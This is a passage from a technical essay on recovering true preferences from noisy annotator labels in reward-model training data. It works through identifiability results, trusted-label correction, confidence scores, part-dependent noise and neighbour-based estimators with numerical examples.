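The learner can estimate these three totals but not the numbers that produced them. To work backwards, call the two unknown recording probabilities a and b, with sum s and product p. Both satisfy t² = st − p. Averaging that equation over the two true labels gives m₂ = s·m₁ − p, and multiplying it by t before averaging gives m₃ = s·m₂ − p·m₁. Solving the pair gives

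s = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) = 0.066 / 0.06 = 1.1

p = s·m₁ − m₂ = 0.24.

The equation t² = 1.1t − 0.24 has the solutions 0.8 and 0.3, and η is then (0.60 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.6.

Two labels give only m₁ and m₂, which cannot determine three unknowns. For example, η = 0.5 with flip rates of 0.155 and 0.355 also gives m₁ = 0.60 and m₂ = 0.42. Only the third number differs, at 0.324 instead of 0.318. This gap is so small that, by a standard large-sample calculation, estimating η to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 5,200 sets of three labels, all with the same η and flip rates.

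The general proof rests on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s about three-way arrays, which are three-dimensional tables. Three labels produce a 2 × 2 × 2 array, with one cell for each combination such as A, A, B. Each cell is the sum of a contribution from true A's and one from true B's, and independence makes each contribution a product. The *Kruskal rank* of a matrix is the largest number r such that every set of r rows is linearly independent. With K classes and n labels, there is guaranteed to be only one way to split the array into such products if the Kruskal ranks of the n transition matrices add up to at least 2K + n − 1. For a comparison, K is 2 and an informative label's matrix has rank 2, so three labels reach the required 6, while two labels reach only 4 and need 5.

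Nguyen and colleagues derive a different requirement, 2K − 1 labels per example for K classes. They object that "informative" is hard to translate into a property an annotator should have, and their result drops that condition. A dataset with 1,000 categories would need 1,999 labels per image. For comparisons, which have two classes, both results require three labels. Dropping the condition does not help in that case, because if ρ_A + ρ_B = 1 then a equals b, and the formula for s divides zero by zero.

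### Which solution is the right one

The equations give the numbers 0.8 and 0.3 but don't determine which belongs to true A's. Swapping them gives η = 0.4, ρ_A = 0.7 and ρ_B = 0.8, with the same distribution of observed labels. Liu and colleagues therefore call T(x) identifiable "up to label permutation", meaning that it can be determined except for a possible swap of the labels' names.

The learner has to rule out one solution by assuming that annotators do better than chance, meaning ρ_A + ρ_B is below 1. This must hold in every group of comparisons that the learner solves separately. If the expert's judgement counts as true and 70% of a group's annotators choose against it whichever response is better, the equations return flip rates of 0.3 instead of 0.7 and the wrong answer for every comparison in the group.

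### Comparisons with one fixed answer

Kruskal's theorem also requires both true labels to have positive probability at the same x. If A is always the right answer to a comparison, then m₂ equals m₁ squared, and the formula for s again divides zero by zero.

*Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) applies Kruskal's theorem to a related problem and proves that its model is identifiable except for a set of parameter values with measure zero. Values drawn at random would almost never fall in such a set, so mathematicians usually ignore it. But comparisons with η equal to 0 or 1 are exceptions of this kind, and they may make up most of a dataset. If the true preference is an expert's settled judgement or the majority's choice, every comparison has one fixed answer, so η is always 0 or 1.

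Extra labels are still useful in that case because they give an estimate of m₁. If each flip rate is below one half, the majority label is correct and the minority's share is the flip rate. Assuming that both rates are below one half is stronger than assuming that annotators do better than chance, because it excludes the pair ρ_A = 0.05 and ρ_B = 0.6. Even then, only one of the two rates can be estimated, since the other applies to a true label that never occurs for this comparison.

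If the true preference is the annotator's own judgement on reflection, η can lie strictly between 0 and 1, but three people may have three different true preferences, so their labels do not share one hidden true label as the theorem requires. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) considers annotators who each have a fixed answer. Labels from a random sample of them estimate the share p of the population that prefers a response, with a variance of p(1 − p)/m for m labels. When p is 0.7, an estimate from three labels has a standard error of 0.26. More labels make the estimate more precise, but they cannot separate slips from real differences in taste. To separate them, the developer would have to ask the same person three times, and someone who remembers their first answer does not give an independent second one.

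### Pooling easy and hard comparisons

In practice, a learner can avoid the fixed-answer problem by pooling comparisons and treating each group as a single x. η then becomes the share of the group in which A is the right answer. Both true labels occur within the group, and each comparison supplies one set of three labels. Pooling requires the extra assumption that every comparison in the group has the same flip rates.

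Suppose it doesn't hold. True labels are evenly split. Half of the comparisons are easy, with a flip rate of 0.05 for both labels, and the other half are hard, with a flip rate of 0.40. Averaging over the two halves gives m₁ = 0.5, m₂ = 0.356 and m₃ = 0.284. The equations return the correct η = 0.5, but they give a flip rate of about 0.17, while the true average is 0.225.

The estimate is too low because the equations rely on how often labels agree. Under symmetric flips at rate ρ with evenly split true labels, agreement depends on the square of 1 − 2ρ, and squaring gives the easy comparisons extra weight. The equations therefore underestimate the average flip rate for any mixture of different symmetric rates.

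Correcting individual comparisons with the pooled rate also gives wrong probabilities. If A is certainly preferred in a hard comparison, 60% of its labels say A, and the correction gives an η of 0.65 instead of 1. For an easy comparison, the same correction gives 1.19, which is not a possible probability. No single rate can avoid these errors. Liu and colleagues prove that using one matrix for two groups causes a combined error at least proportional to the distance between the groups' true matrices. Here the two errors add up to at least 0.35, the gap between the rates.

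With three labels per comparison, the equations fit the pooled data exactly, so the mistake can't be detected from the fit. A fourth label can expose it. In this example, the pooled solution predicts a two-two split in 12% of comparisons, but the actual share is 18%.

Letting every annotator have separate flip rates for every comparison makes the model too flexible, because it then has more unknown rates than labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, describes MultiPref, a dataset with two crowdworker labels and two expert labels for each of 10,461 comparisons. With two flip rates for each label, the model would have 83,688 unknown rates and only 41,844 labels.

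Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds*, reduce this number by assuming that similar annotators have similar patterns of error. They train one network on everyone's labels to predict T(x), adjust the network's last layer for each annotator, and then refine the result using annotators with similar networks. They first collect distilled examples, so the method also has the coverage problem of bounded noise. Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024), in *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, note that most identifiability proofs for this kind of model assume that error rates are the same for every item. They use several annotators to handle the exceptions.

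Finer groups reduce the pooling error but leave fewer comparisons in each group. *Whose Gold?* also notes that few datasets keep each annotator's label. For example, PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item, and HelpSteer2 releases only combined scores. If a dataset has one label per example, the labels of two near neighbours can substitute for the missing ones, provided that all three examples have the same true label. The next section discusses this assumption.

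### Labels that are not independent

In these equations, agreement between annotators counts as evidence of accuracy, even when they agree because they made the same error. In the extreme case, the second and third annotators copy the first, so m₁, m₂ and m₃ are all 0.60. The equations then give flip rates of zero, no matter how often the first annotator was wrong.

Discussion between annotators has a milder version of this effect. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long research reports, three annotators with PhDs ranked the reports separately and then discussed any inconsistencies. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. If these were agreement rates between two labels with symmetric flips and evenly split true labels, they would imply flip rates of about 0.25 and 0.08. Discussion may well have corrected errors, but one confident annotator may also have persuaded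 the others. Agreement would rise either way, so we can't tell from the higher figure which happened. Only the rankings made before the discussion could meet the theorem's conditions.

Annotators can also make the same errors without communicating. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* is about labels that change when working conditions affect an annotator's state, and it introduces the term "correlated rater state bias". For instance, if three people label the same comparison at the end of equally long shifts, tiredness could make all three more likely to choose the answer that takes less effort to judge.

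Annotators who share a preference for longer responses can still err independently on a given comparison. If everyone has a ρ_B of 0.35 for that comparison and each person errs separately, three labels satisfy the theorem. Their errors become dependent when the learner pools comparisons in which the longer response is better with others in which it is worse, because everyone is then more likely to err on the same comparisons.

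### Trusted labels for the same comparisons

Im and Grigas conclude from their lower bound that learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean examples or strong assumptions about the data. Clean examples help with the flip rates only if the developer also has ordinary recorded labels, or some substitute, for the same examples.

The earlier example, with η = 0.6, ρ_A = 0.2, ρ_B = 0.3 and therefore η̃ = 0.6, shows why. Suppose a developer learns η from trusted labels on one batch of comparisons and η̃ from ordinary labels on another batch of the same kind. The basic identity becomes 0.6 = 0.6(1 − ρ_A) + 0.4ρ_B, or 3ρ_A = 2ρ_B. The true rates satisfy this equation, but so does ρ_A = ρ_B = 0, because the 12% of comparisons mislabeled B cancel the 12% mislabeled A.

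With both labels for the same 1,000 comparisons, the developer can count each kind of error:

| | Recorded A | Recorded B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly A | 480 | 120 |
| Truly B | 120 | 280 |

The rates are 120/600 = 0.2 and 120/400 = 0.3. Error-free annotators would produce the same row and column totals, but with zeros in place of the two 120s. Unlike the three-label theorem, this count works whether or not each comparison has a fixed answer. But if the target is the annotator's own judgement on reflection, the trusted label must come from the same person taking a careful second look.

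Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, introduced an early and influential version of the idea called Gold Loss Correction. It estimates one transition matrix for the whole dataset, as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted data to predict the recorded label.
2. Run it on the trusted examples, and average its predictions separately for each true class. Each average becomes one row of the matrix.
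3. Train a second classifier to predict true labels. For untrusted examples, multiply its predictions by the matrix before comparing them with the recorded labels. For trusted examples, leave the predictions as they are.

The trusted examples do not need recorded labels, because the first classifier predicts them. This assumes that the recorded label is independent of the true label once x is known. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because annotators don't usually have access to the true label, and prove that it holds whenever each x has only one possible true label.

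When both labels can be true for the same x, the assumption implies that annotators are as likely to record A when B is truly preferred as when A is. Then ρ_A + ρ_B = 1, and the recorded label carries no information about the true one. If every comparison had the rates in the table, the first classifier would predict A with probability 0.6 each time, and averaging those predictions would give flip rates of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.2 and 0.3. Gold Loss Correction therefore suits comparisons judged against an expert's fixed answer, but the three-label equations break down for those comparisons unless the learner pools them.

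Hendrycks and colleagues tested the correction on film reviews with two possible labels, flipping labels at rates from 0 to 100% and trusting 5% of the data. Averaged over those rates, the error was 25% with the correction, 49% without it, and 37% when they trained on the trusted reviews alone. They flipped labels at the same rate for every review, so a single matrix could describe the noise. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10 images when the noisy labels came from a weak classifier whose mistakes depended on the image. With 1% of the data trusted, the correction reduced the error from 28.3% to 26.9%.

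### What a trusted subset costs

If a flip rate is 0.2, estimating it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes

n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246

trusted comparisons with the relevant true label. For a single rate this is cheap.

The number of trusted comparisons needed grows quickly once the error rate is allowed to vary. A developer who suspects that errors depend on the difference in length and on how close the preference is might use four bands for each. Each of the 16 combinations needs two rates, one for when the longer response is truly better and one for when the shorter response is. Estimating all 32 rates would take about 7,900 trusted comparisons, and halving the margin of error to 0.025 would raise that to about 31,500.

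Even those figures assume that the comparisons are spread evenly over the 32 combinations. If one combination accounts for 1% of the data, a random sample needs about 24,600 trusted comparisons to include 246 from it. The developer can choose comparisons by length before labeling them, but not by which response is truly better, because that requires the trusted label.

Trusted labels can still be better value than repeated ones. In the running example, estimating both flip rates to within 0.05 takes about 810 comparisons if each has one trusted and one ordinary label, but about 2,300 comparisons, or nearly 7,000 labels, if each has three ordinary labels. The trusted subset is therefore cheaper if a trusted label costs less than about seven and a half times as much as an ordinary one. It also avoids the assumption that errors are independent across annotators.

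All of this depends on the trusted labels being right. Suppose true labels are evenly split, 20% of ordinary labels are flipped, and 10% of trusted labels are wrong, independently of errors in the ordinary ones. The two sets then disagree in 26% of cases, so the developer overestimates the flip rate by more than the margin of error the 246 comparisons were meant to give. If experts and annotators tend to make the same mistakes, the estimate is too low instead.

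Selection can also bias the estimated flip rates. *DeepResearch RewardBench* discarded items on which its annotators could not agree, because the responses might have different strengths and no clear winner. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a trusted subset built the same way would leave out the hardest comparisons, where ordinary annotators may be least reliable, and so would understate their flip rates.

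For some comparisons, it is also unclear whose label to trust. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build large preference datasets with human and AI labels, divides its "gold" set into objective preferences and potentially controversial ones. It acknowledges that some preferences are inherently ill-defined, even when annotators follow a structured procedure. For the controversial preferences, the developer first has to choose whose preference counts as true, and so does anyone who supplies clean labels to a method such as Pan and colleagues' CleanRM.

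### Confidence scores

The third approach requires a probability along with each label. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* defines the confidence score r as the probability that the recorded label is correct, given the example and that label. In the running example, 48 of every 60 recorded A's are correct, so their score is 0.8. For recorded B's, 28 of every 40 are correct, so the score is 0.7.

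If both scores were available for the same x, they would be enough. Writing r_A and r_B for them,

η = r_A·η̃ + (1 − r_B)(1 − η̃) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.6,

and the flip rates follow from Bayes' rule. But a comparison with one label has only one score. Suppose that the label is A, with r_A = 0.8 and η̃ = 0.6. All the learner then knows is that η(1 − ρ_A) = 0.48 and (1 − η)ρ_B = 0.12. Even if annotators do better than chance, η could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.8, so the score does not quite settle which response is more likely to be truly preferred.

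The paper makes further assumptions to estimate the missing quantities. For a comparison recorded as A, its method estimates 1 − ρ_A as r_A·η̃/η, taking η from the classifier being trained, and updates the estimate after each pass through the data. It replaces the missing rate ρ_B with an average over the examples recorded as B. This is another form of pooling, and would hide a bias towards length. With more than two classes, the method also assumes that, once an error has occurred, the example does not affect which wrong label appears, and it uses anchor points to estimate the probability of each wrong label. Comparisons don't need this step because they have only one possible wrong label.

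Scores do not have to be exact. In tests on artificial data, the method still performed well after the researchers added random errors that averaged zero, with a standard deviation of up to 0.6, and kept the resulting scores between 0 and 1. But annotators who are consistently overconfident would make their own labels look cleaner than they are. If they overstate both scores by 0.1, giving 0.9 and 0.8, the formulas above return flip rates of about 0.13 and 0.16 instead of 0.2 and 0.3.

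The confidence scores in the paper's experiments came from classifiers, not people. For Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping photographs, the researchers trained a classifier on images with curated labels and used its predictions to score the noisy ones. The scores therefore extended information from a trusted subset to the rest of the data.

### What "slightly better" would have to mean

Many annotators already give a rating that resembles a confidence score. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 models marked the chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". In training, Meta treated the first two ratings as the same and discarded comparisons with the other two.

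"Slightly better" ordinarily describes how much better one answer is. To serve as a confidence score, it would have to mean that the recorded choice has some stated chance of being correct, such as 75%. An annotator may be certain that one answer is better by a small margin, perhaps because the other contains a single spelling mistake. Another may see that two medical answers contradict each other, so one must be much better, without being sure which.

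Liu, Pan and colleagues propose a guideline telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would consider the response better. The annotator's answer then estimates η, if the true preference is that of a randomly chosen member of the population. That answer is still not the probability that the recorded label is right. If the majority's preference counts as true, an annotator who correctly reports a 75–25 split should have a confidence score close to 1.

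The analysis behind the guideline also assumes away much of the problem by requiring the annotators' numerical answers to average out to the population's true preference for every comparison, whatever scale they use. For a plain choice between A and B, this means that η̃ = η. That can happen even with errors, as in the running example, where mistakes in the two directions cancel. It fails for the length-biased annotators, who turn an η of 0.4 into an η̃ of 0.59. As an analogy, Liu, Pan and colleagues cite a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was within a pound of the truth. Averaging worked there because the guesses were too high about as much as they were too low, but it would not remove an error that everyone shared. The researchers prove that, if the assumption holds, finer scales help a reward model learn from limited data, but this does not identify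 the flip rates.

A developer could instead compare "slightly better" choices with trusted labels to measure how often the choices are correct. Checking that 75% of them are correct, to within 5 percentage points, takes about 290 trusted comparisons for that level of the scale. But the score has to be right for each kind of comparison, not just on average. If annotators are right 90% of the time when they call the shorter response slightly better and 60% of the time when they say it of the longer one, an even mix averages 75%. The developer would need separate checks for the two cases, and for any other feature that might sway the annotators.

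## Proofs that share error rates across parts and neighbours

Measuring flip rates separately for every kind of comparison soon uses up a developer's trusted labels. The developer can instead assume that comparisons share error rates. A comparison's flip rates might be a blend of a few basic rates, or match those of its neighbours or its group. Labels on one comparison then give information about errors on another. Researchers have built methods on each of these assumptions, some with identifiability theorems. All the methods need a way to tell which examples are alike, which is harder for pairs of texts than for photographs.

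### Building T(x) from parts

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, start from psychological evidence that people recognise objects by their parts. If a dog's pointed ears lead an annotator to label it a cat, other photographs with similar ears should attract the same mistake. *Part-dependent noise* is the assumption that T(x) is a weighted sum of a few matrices, one for each part:

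T(x) ≈ h₁(x)P₁ + h₂(x)P₂ + … + h_r(x)P_r.

Here r is the number of parts, P_j is the transition matrix for part j, and the weight h_j(x) measures how much part j contributes to example x. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the sum is always a valid transition matrix. The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the recorded labels, and use it to turn each example into a list of numbers, called its representation.
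2. Find r parts, and a set of weights for each example, so that the weighted sum of the parts comes as close as possible to the example's representation.
3. Find anchor points for each label. At an anchor point for A, the flip rate ρ_A is one minus the recorded probability of A.
4. Choose the part matrices whose weighted sums best match the flip rates at the anchor points.
5. Rebuild T(x) for every other example, using its weights from step 2.

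For a comparison, this makes each flip rate a weighted average. Suppose there are two parts, accuracy and tone, and two anchor points where A is certainly better. One has weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for tone, and annotators record A 86% of the time. The other has weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and they record A 76% of the time. If a and t are the two parts' flip rates for true A's, then

0.8a + 0.2t = 0.14

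0.3a + 0.7t = 0.24,

so a = 0.1 and t = 0.3. A third comparison with equal weights must then have ρ_A = 0.2, even if nobody knows which of its responses is better.

Xia and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, many combinations of weights and part matrices give the same T(x). They remove the ambiguity by assuming that the weights from step 2, which describe what an example is made of, also describe where its errors come from. They also assume that each label has at least r anchor points. Given the weights and the flip rates at the anchor points, step 4 is a convex problem, so any locally best solution is also globally best.

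This is a construction rather than an identifiability theorem. If both assumptions hold exactly, algebra does determine the part matrices, provided the anchor points have sufficiently different weights. If the two anchor points above had accuracy weights of 0.50 and 0.55, an error of 0.01 in one recorded probability would change the estimated gap between a and t by 0.2, which is as large as the true gap.

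Xia and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions may be strong. As a safeguard, they add a correction to the fitted matrices, start it at zero, and train it with the classifier. The correction can reduce some of the misfit, but it does not restore a guarantee because the method learns it from recorded labels alone.

### Finding anchor points

When nobody supplies anchor points, Xia and colleagues choose them from the noisy data. Like earlier work, they look for examples whose recorded label is almost certain. This search can fail in two ways under instance-dependent noise.

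The method can pick examples that are not anchor points. A comparison with η = 0.9 and no errors has η̃ = 0.9, which is higher than the η̃ of either true anchor point above. The method would treat it as an anchor point with a flip rate of 0.1, although its flip rate is zero.

The search also tends to pick anchor points where annotators seldom err. In the example, it would find comparisons mostly about accuracy before any mostly about tone. The anchor points would then have similar weights, and the equations would give little information about tone.

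*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) adds that the approach needs a model that predicts the recorded probabilities accurately, which is difficult with many classes or few examples. Even with a perfect model, the number of anchor points limits the precision of the estimate. A small region of the data may contain no anchor points, which makes local flip rates hard to estimate.

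### What the parts and anchor points of a comparison would be

Accuracy, tone and length are natural candidates for the parts of a comparison, but each part has to specify which response has the advantage. In the earlier example of annotators who favour longer responses, ρ_A = 0.05 and ρ_B = 0.35 when A is longer, and the rates are reversed when B is longer. Two parts, "A is longer" and "B is longer", can represent this exactly. A single part for "the lengths differ" would average the two cases, giving 0.2 for both rates and hiding the bias. Step 2 does not ensure that the parts it finds make this distinction, or that a person would recognise them as accuracy or tone.

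The weights for errors also probably differ from the weights for features. Suppose a 300-word answer is wrong only because of one digit. Reconstructing its representation might put a weight of 0.95 on tone and 0.05 on accuracy, since the digit is such a small part of the text. With the part rates above, the method would predict a flip rate of 0.29. But if annotators' errors depend only on whether they notice the digit, the true rate is the accuracy rate, 0.1.

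A weighted average also cannot represent parts that interact. If a confident tone makes annotators overlook factual mistakes, the two together could produce a flip rate of 0.45, but a weighted average of part rates of 0.1 and 0.3 cannot exceed 0.3. A developer could add a part for "confident and wrong", but the list of such combinations grows quickly. Cheng and colleagues argue more generally that such a simple form for T(x) is bound to approximate the real one badly.

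What counts as an anchor point depends on whose preference is treated as the true one. If the true preference is an expert's settled judgement or the majority's choice, every comparison is an anchor point for one label or the other, but the developer needs trusted labels to find out which. If the true preference is the annotator's own judgement on reflection, an anchor point is a comparison that everyone would agree on after careful thought, such as a correct answer paired with a page of gibberish.

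Comparisons make anchor points easier to find in one way. Swapping the two responses turns an anchor point for A into one for B, so a single set can serve both labels. A developer can also make anchor points by pairing a good response with a damaged copy of it.

But annotators are least likely to make mistakes on comparisons obvious enough to serve as anchor points. As in Im and Grigas's lower bound, the flip rates of these comparisons may give no information about those of closer ones. Part-dependent noise avoids this problem by assuming that two comparisons with the same weights have the same flip rates, however close the choice is. That assumption conflicts with boundary-consistent noise, where errors become more frequent near a tie, unless the weights reflect how close the comparison is.

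### Borrowing labels from two neighbours

Zhu, Song and Liu look for examples that share a true label, rather than examples whose true label is certain. They assume *clusterability*, which means that an example and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label. The neighbours' recorded labels can then serve as the second and third labels that the three-label equations need.

Their estimator finds each example's two nearest neighbours by the angle between representations taken from just before a network's final layer. When there are two possible labels, it counts how often each single label, each of the four pairs and each of the eight triples occurs. It then searches for the transition matrix and the share of each true label that best reproduce those frequencies.

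The main theorem of Zhu, Song and Liu applies to datasets where every example has the same transition matrix. The exact frequencies determine this matrix uniquely if clusterability holds, the matrix is invertible, and each true label is more likely to be kept than changed to any particular wrong one. For comparisons, the last condition means that both flip rates are below one half.

The estimator also uses more of the data than anchor-point methods do. Under some simplifying conditions, its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, whereas an anchor-point method's error depends in the same way on the number of anchor points. With 100 examples for every anchor point, the estimator's error would be ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

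A corollary extends the theorem to instance-dependent noise by dividing the data into neighbourhoods, each with its own matrix. A neighbourhood has to be small enough that all its examples share the same flip rates, but large enough to contain both true labels. If every example's true label is A, the neighbourhood provides no information about ρ_B.

In one set of image experiments, Zhu, Song and Liu used neighbourhoods of 250 images and filled this gap from the matrix for the whole dataset. For each true label, they averaged the local and global estimates, weighting the local one by that label's estimated share of the neighbourhood. With length-biased annotators, this would lose local information about the bias. Where A is longer and is truly better 90% of the time, the bias shows in ρ_B, but the global estimate would get nine-tenths of the weight in estimating it.

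### Three requirements, and what happens at a boundary

Borrowing labels works only if the three examples have the same true label, the same flip rates and independent errors. These are separate requirements, and different comparisons break them:

| Requirement | At a boundary between true labels | A comparison that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Same true label | Fails, because some neighbours lie on the other side | A neighbour's response contains a wrong digit |
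| Same flip rates | Can still hold | In a neighbour, the other response is the longer one |
| Independent errors | Can still hold | One annotator ranked several responses, and the developer split the ranking into pairs |

The case in the last row could be common. A comparison's nearest neighbours are likely to share its prompt, and often one of its responses. If one annotator judged them all and misread the shared response, the misreading would affect every label.

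At a boundary, the estimator counts real changes in the true label as errors. Suppose that A and B are equally common, every recorded label is correct, and 10% of examples have a nearest neighbour on the other side of a boundary. An example and its neighbour then disagree 10% of the time. Clusterability allows only errors to cause disagreement, so the estimator would infer errors even though there are none. A uniform flip rate of about 5.3% would produce the same disagreement, since 2 × 0.053 × 0.947 is about 0.10.

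Zhu, Song and Liu discuss a weaker assumption that lets neighbours sometimes have different true labels. They expect the estimate to lie between the true matrix and one that counts every mismatched neighbour as an extra error. In this example, the estimated flip rate would be between 0 and 10%.

Local estimates near the boundary can be much further off. Where half of a point's neighbours lie on the other side, half of the pairs have different labels, so the estimated flip rate is one half even if the annotators are perfect. The estimated errors would then peak at the boundary and fall on either side, just as boundary-consistent noise would produce. A developer therefore cannot use neighbours' labels to test whether annotators make more mistakes near ties.

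When one matrix is used for the whole dataset, unequal difficulty lowers the estimate, as it does with repeated labels, because the neighbours of a hard comparison are probably hard too. The two biases could cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to.

If η is 0.7, two almost identical examples could still have different true labels by chance. To explain why neighbours would share a true label, Liu and colleagues use a model in which examples come from a limited set of patterns and one true label is drawn for each group of three close examples. In a large enough dataset, every pattern appears at least three times, so an example's nearest neighbours are exact repeats of it. They illustrate this with three people who submit identical credit card applications and three cat photographs that a network encodes in the same way.

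The model therefore assumes the shared label, and the theorem proves only that the repeats will exist. The required dataset size also looks too small. At that size, even the rarest pattern is expected to appear just over four times, but a pattern with an expected count of four has about a 24% chance of appearing fewer than three times. A larger dataset would fix this, but exact repeats are unlikely among long written responses however many a developer collects, so the neighbours of a comparison will usually be different texts.

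### One digit apart

Two comparisons can have nearly identical text and opposite true preferences. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" In one comparison, response A is "The answer is 408" and response B is "About 400." The second comparison changes only one digit, so that A is "The answer is 468." The correct answer is 408, so someone who wants accurate answers prefers A in the first comparison and B in the second.

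A distance based on wording would make them near neighbours, along with versions containing 418, 428 and so on, so the correct version would be surrounded by incorrect ones. If annotators labelled the comparisons with 408, 418 and 468 perfectly, they would record A, B and B, yet clusterability would imply that at least one of those labels is wrong.

But the flip rates can be the same in all of these comparisons. Suppose that 30% of annotators don't check the sum and choose the more precise answer. They always record A, which is right for 408 and wrong for the others. The rates ρ_A = 0 and ρ_B = 0.3 then describe every version correctly. An assumption that concerns only flip rates can therefore still hold when the digit changes, even though an assumption about true labels fails.

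A better measure of distance might help, but it isn't obvious what it should be. One option is to represent each comparison by the difference between its responses' representations, so that swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If the two responses are "The answer is 408" and "The answer is 468", their representations are nearly the same, so the difference is close to zero in either order. The comparison and its swapped version are then close neighbours by straight-line distance, which Cheng and colleagues use for images, even though their true preferences are opposite. They are as far apart as possible by angle, which Zhu, Song and Liu use.

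Measuring by angle does not solve the problem either. If the prompt changes to "What is 18 × 26?", the correct answer is 468 and the true preference reverses. A representation computed only from the responses would still give the same difference, because the responses have not changed. The representation has to capture whether each response correctly answers its prompt.

A pretrained language model may well encode whether a simple multiplication is right. Clusterability requires that information to outweigh topic, style and wording when the method searches for neighbours. Training the representation on the recorded labels may not give it that weight. Annotators who do not check the arithmetic treat 408 and 468 alike, so their labels do not train the network to separate the two answers. A representation that reliably separated right answers from wrong ones would already do much of what a reward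 model is trained to do.

### Smooth flip rates

Cheng and colleagues make an assumption about flip rates alone. They argue that people tend to mislabel similar-looking images in similar ways, so the closer two examples are, the more similar their transition matrices should be. A network predicts T(x) for each example, and training adds a penalty of

‖T(x_i) − T(x_j)‖²

for each pair of near neighbours that have the same recorded label. The double bars measure the difference between the two matrices. This is known as manifold regularization, because it treats the examples as lying on a smooth surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of possible inputs.

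Smoothness requires flip rates to change gradually, but it does not require T(x) to have a particular formula, unlike part-dependent noise. It also allows neighbours to have different true labels, which clusterability does not, so it can hold for the comparisons with 408 and 468. If annotators' bias towards longer responses grows with the difference in length, ρ_A and ρ_B change gradually as A goes from slightly longer to slightly shorter. But if annotators always favour the longer response to the same extent, ρ_A jumps from 0.05 to 0.35 where the lengths are equal, and the penalty would blur the jump.

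Smoothness alone does not uniquely determine T(x), even with unlimited data, although Cheng and colleagues write that it should. Suppose the learner sets both flip rates to zero for every comparison and η equal to η̃. This fits any recorded data perfectly, and the penalty is zero because T(x) never changes. The learner therefore cannot rule out this solution, even if annotators make many errors.

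To rule it out, the method needs information about true labels. Cheng and colleagues get this from distilled examples, whose more likely true label a bounded-noise test can certify. The network learns error rates by comparing those labels with the recorded ones, and the penalty extends what it learns to similar examples. The method therefore shares the test's limitation. When annotators favoured length, the test never certified the shorter response, so the distilled examples would not show how often annotators reject a better short answer, and the smoothness penalty would have no estimate of that rate to extend.

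The penalty applies only to pairs with the same recorded label, which is also awkward for comparisons. The recorded label is partly random, but T(x) covers both possible true labels and does not depend on which label the annotator recorded. Two almost identical comparisons should therefore have almost identical matrices even if one is recorded as A and the other as B, but the penalty does not apply to such a pair.

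### Groups with common flip rates

Liu and colleagues consider groups of examples that share a transition matrix. Class-dependent noise is the special case with one group. For preference comparisons, a developer might sort prompts into five types, such as coding and medical advice, and split each type by whether the first or second response is longer. That gives ten groups, and the developer can see which group each comparison belongs to.

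Within a known group, one recorded label per comparison can be enough, because features of the comparison can replace the missing labels. A feature that tends to differ between true A's and true B's is like the vote of another, perhaps very unreliable, annotator. Liu and colleagues require the features to be independent of one another once the true label is known, and each to be informative, which for two labels means that its distribution differs between the two true labels. With K labels, K such features identify the transition matrix. Comparisons have two labels, so they need two features, which with the recorded label supply the three votes in the three-label equations.

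If the developer does not know the groups, the learner has to recover both the group and the true label. For |G| groups, there are |G|K combinations, and Liu and colleagues prove that

2|G|K − 1

suitable features are enough. With two labels and ten groups, that is 2 × 10 × 2 − 1 = 39.

The figure of 39 features comes from applying Kruskal's theorem to 20 hidden combinations instead of two true labels. The recorded label has a Kruskal rank of at least 1 and each feature has a rank of at least 2, so the ranks add up to at least 79. For these 40 observations, the theorem requires a total of at least 2 × 20 + 40 − 1 = 79. Thirty-nine features are therefore sufficient, but fewer may be enough in some cases.

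Finding 39 features is difficult, and each must also have a different distribution in each of the 20 combinations and be independent of the others once the group and true label are known. Features of written responses rarely meet these conditions. Longer responses tend to contain more facts, headings and caveats, whichever response is better.

The recorded label must also be independent of the features once the group and true label are known. If annotators favour longer responses, the developer can define the groups by length, but the assumption fails if length still affects errors within a group.

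Ignoring this can lead the method to recover something other than the true preference. Suppose a developer treats all comparisons as one group and uses word count and number of headings as the two features. Both features indicate which response is longer, and labels from length-biased annotators partly do too. The method infers the hidden variable that best explains why the features and labels agree, and that variable may be length. It would then treat length as the true preference and count an annotator's correct choice of a shorter answer as an error.

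Even when every condition holds, Kruskal's theorem identifies the 20 combinations without showing which group and true label each one has. If both flip rates are below one half in every group, the learner can tell which ten combinations are true A's, since annotators usually record those as A. But each group's transition matrix needs one combination of true A's and one of true B's, and the theorem does not show which two belong to the same group. The developer would need to know more about the groups to match them.

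Liu and colleagues also use the theorem to interpret part-dependent noise. Examples with the same weights have the same matrix, so each distinct set of weights forms one group. If the weights can take any value, almost every comparison is a group of its own. Rounding the weights of three parts to the nearest tenth leaves 66 possible sets, and for two labels the formula then requires 263 features. Unless the weights take very few values, the theorem is therefore little help with part-dependent noise, and the method has to rely on its anchor points.

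## Proofs that rely on one score per response or on rare corruption

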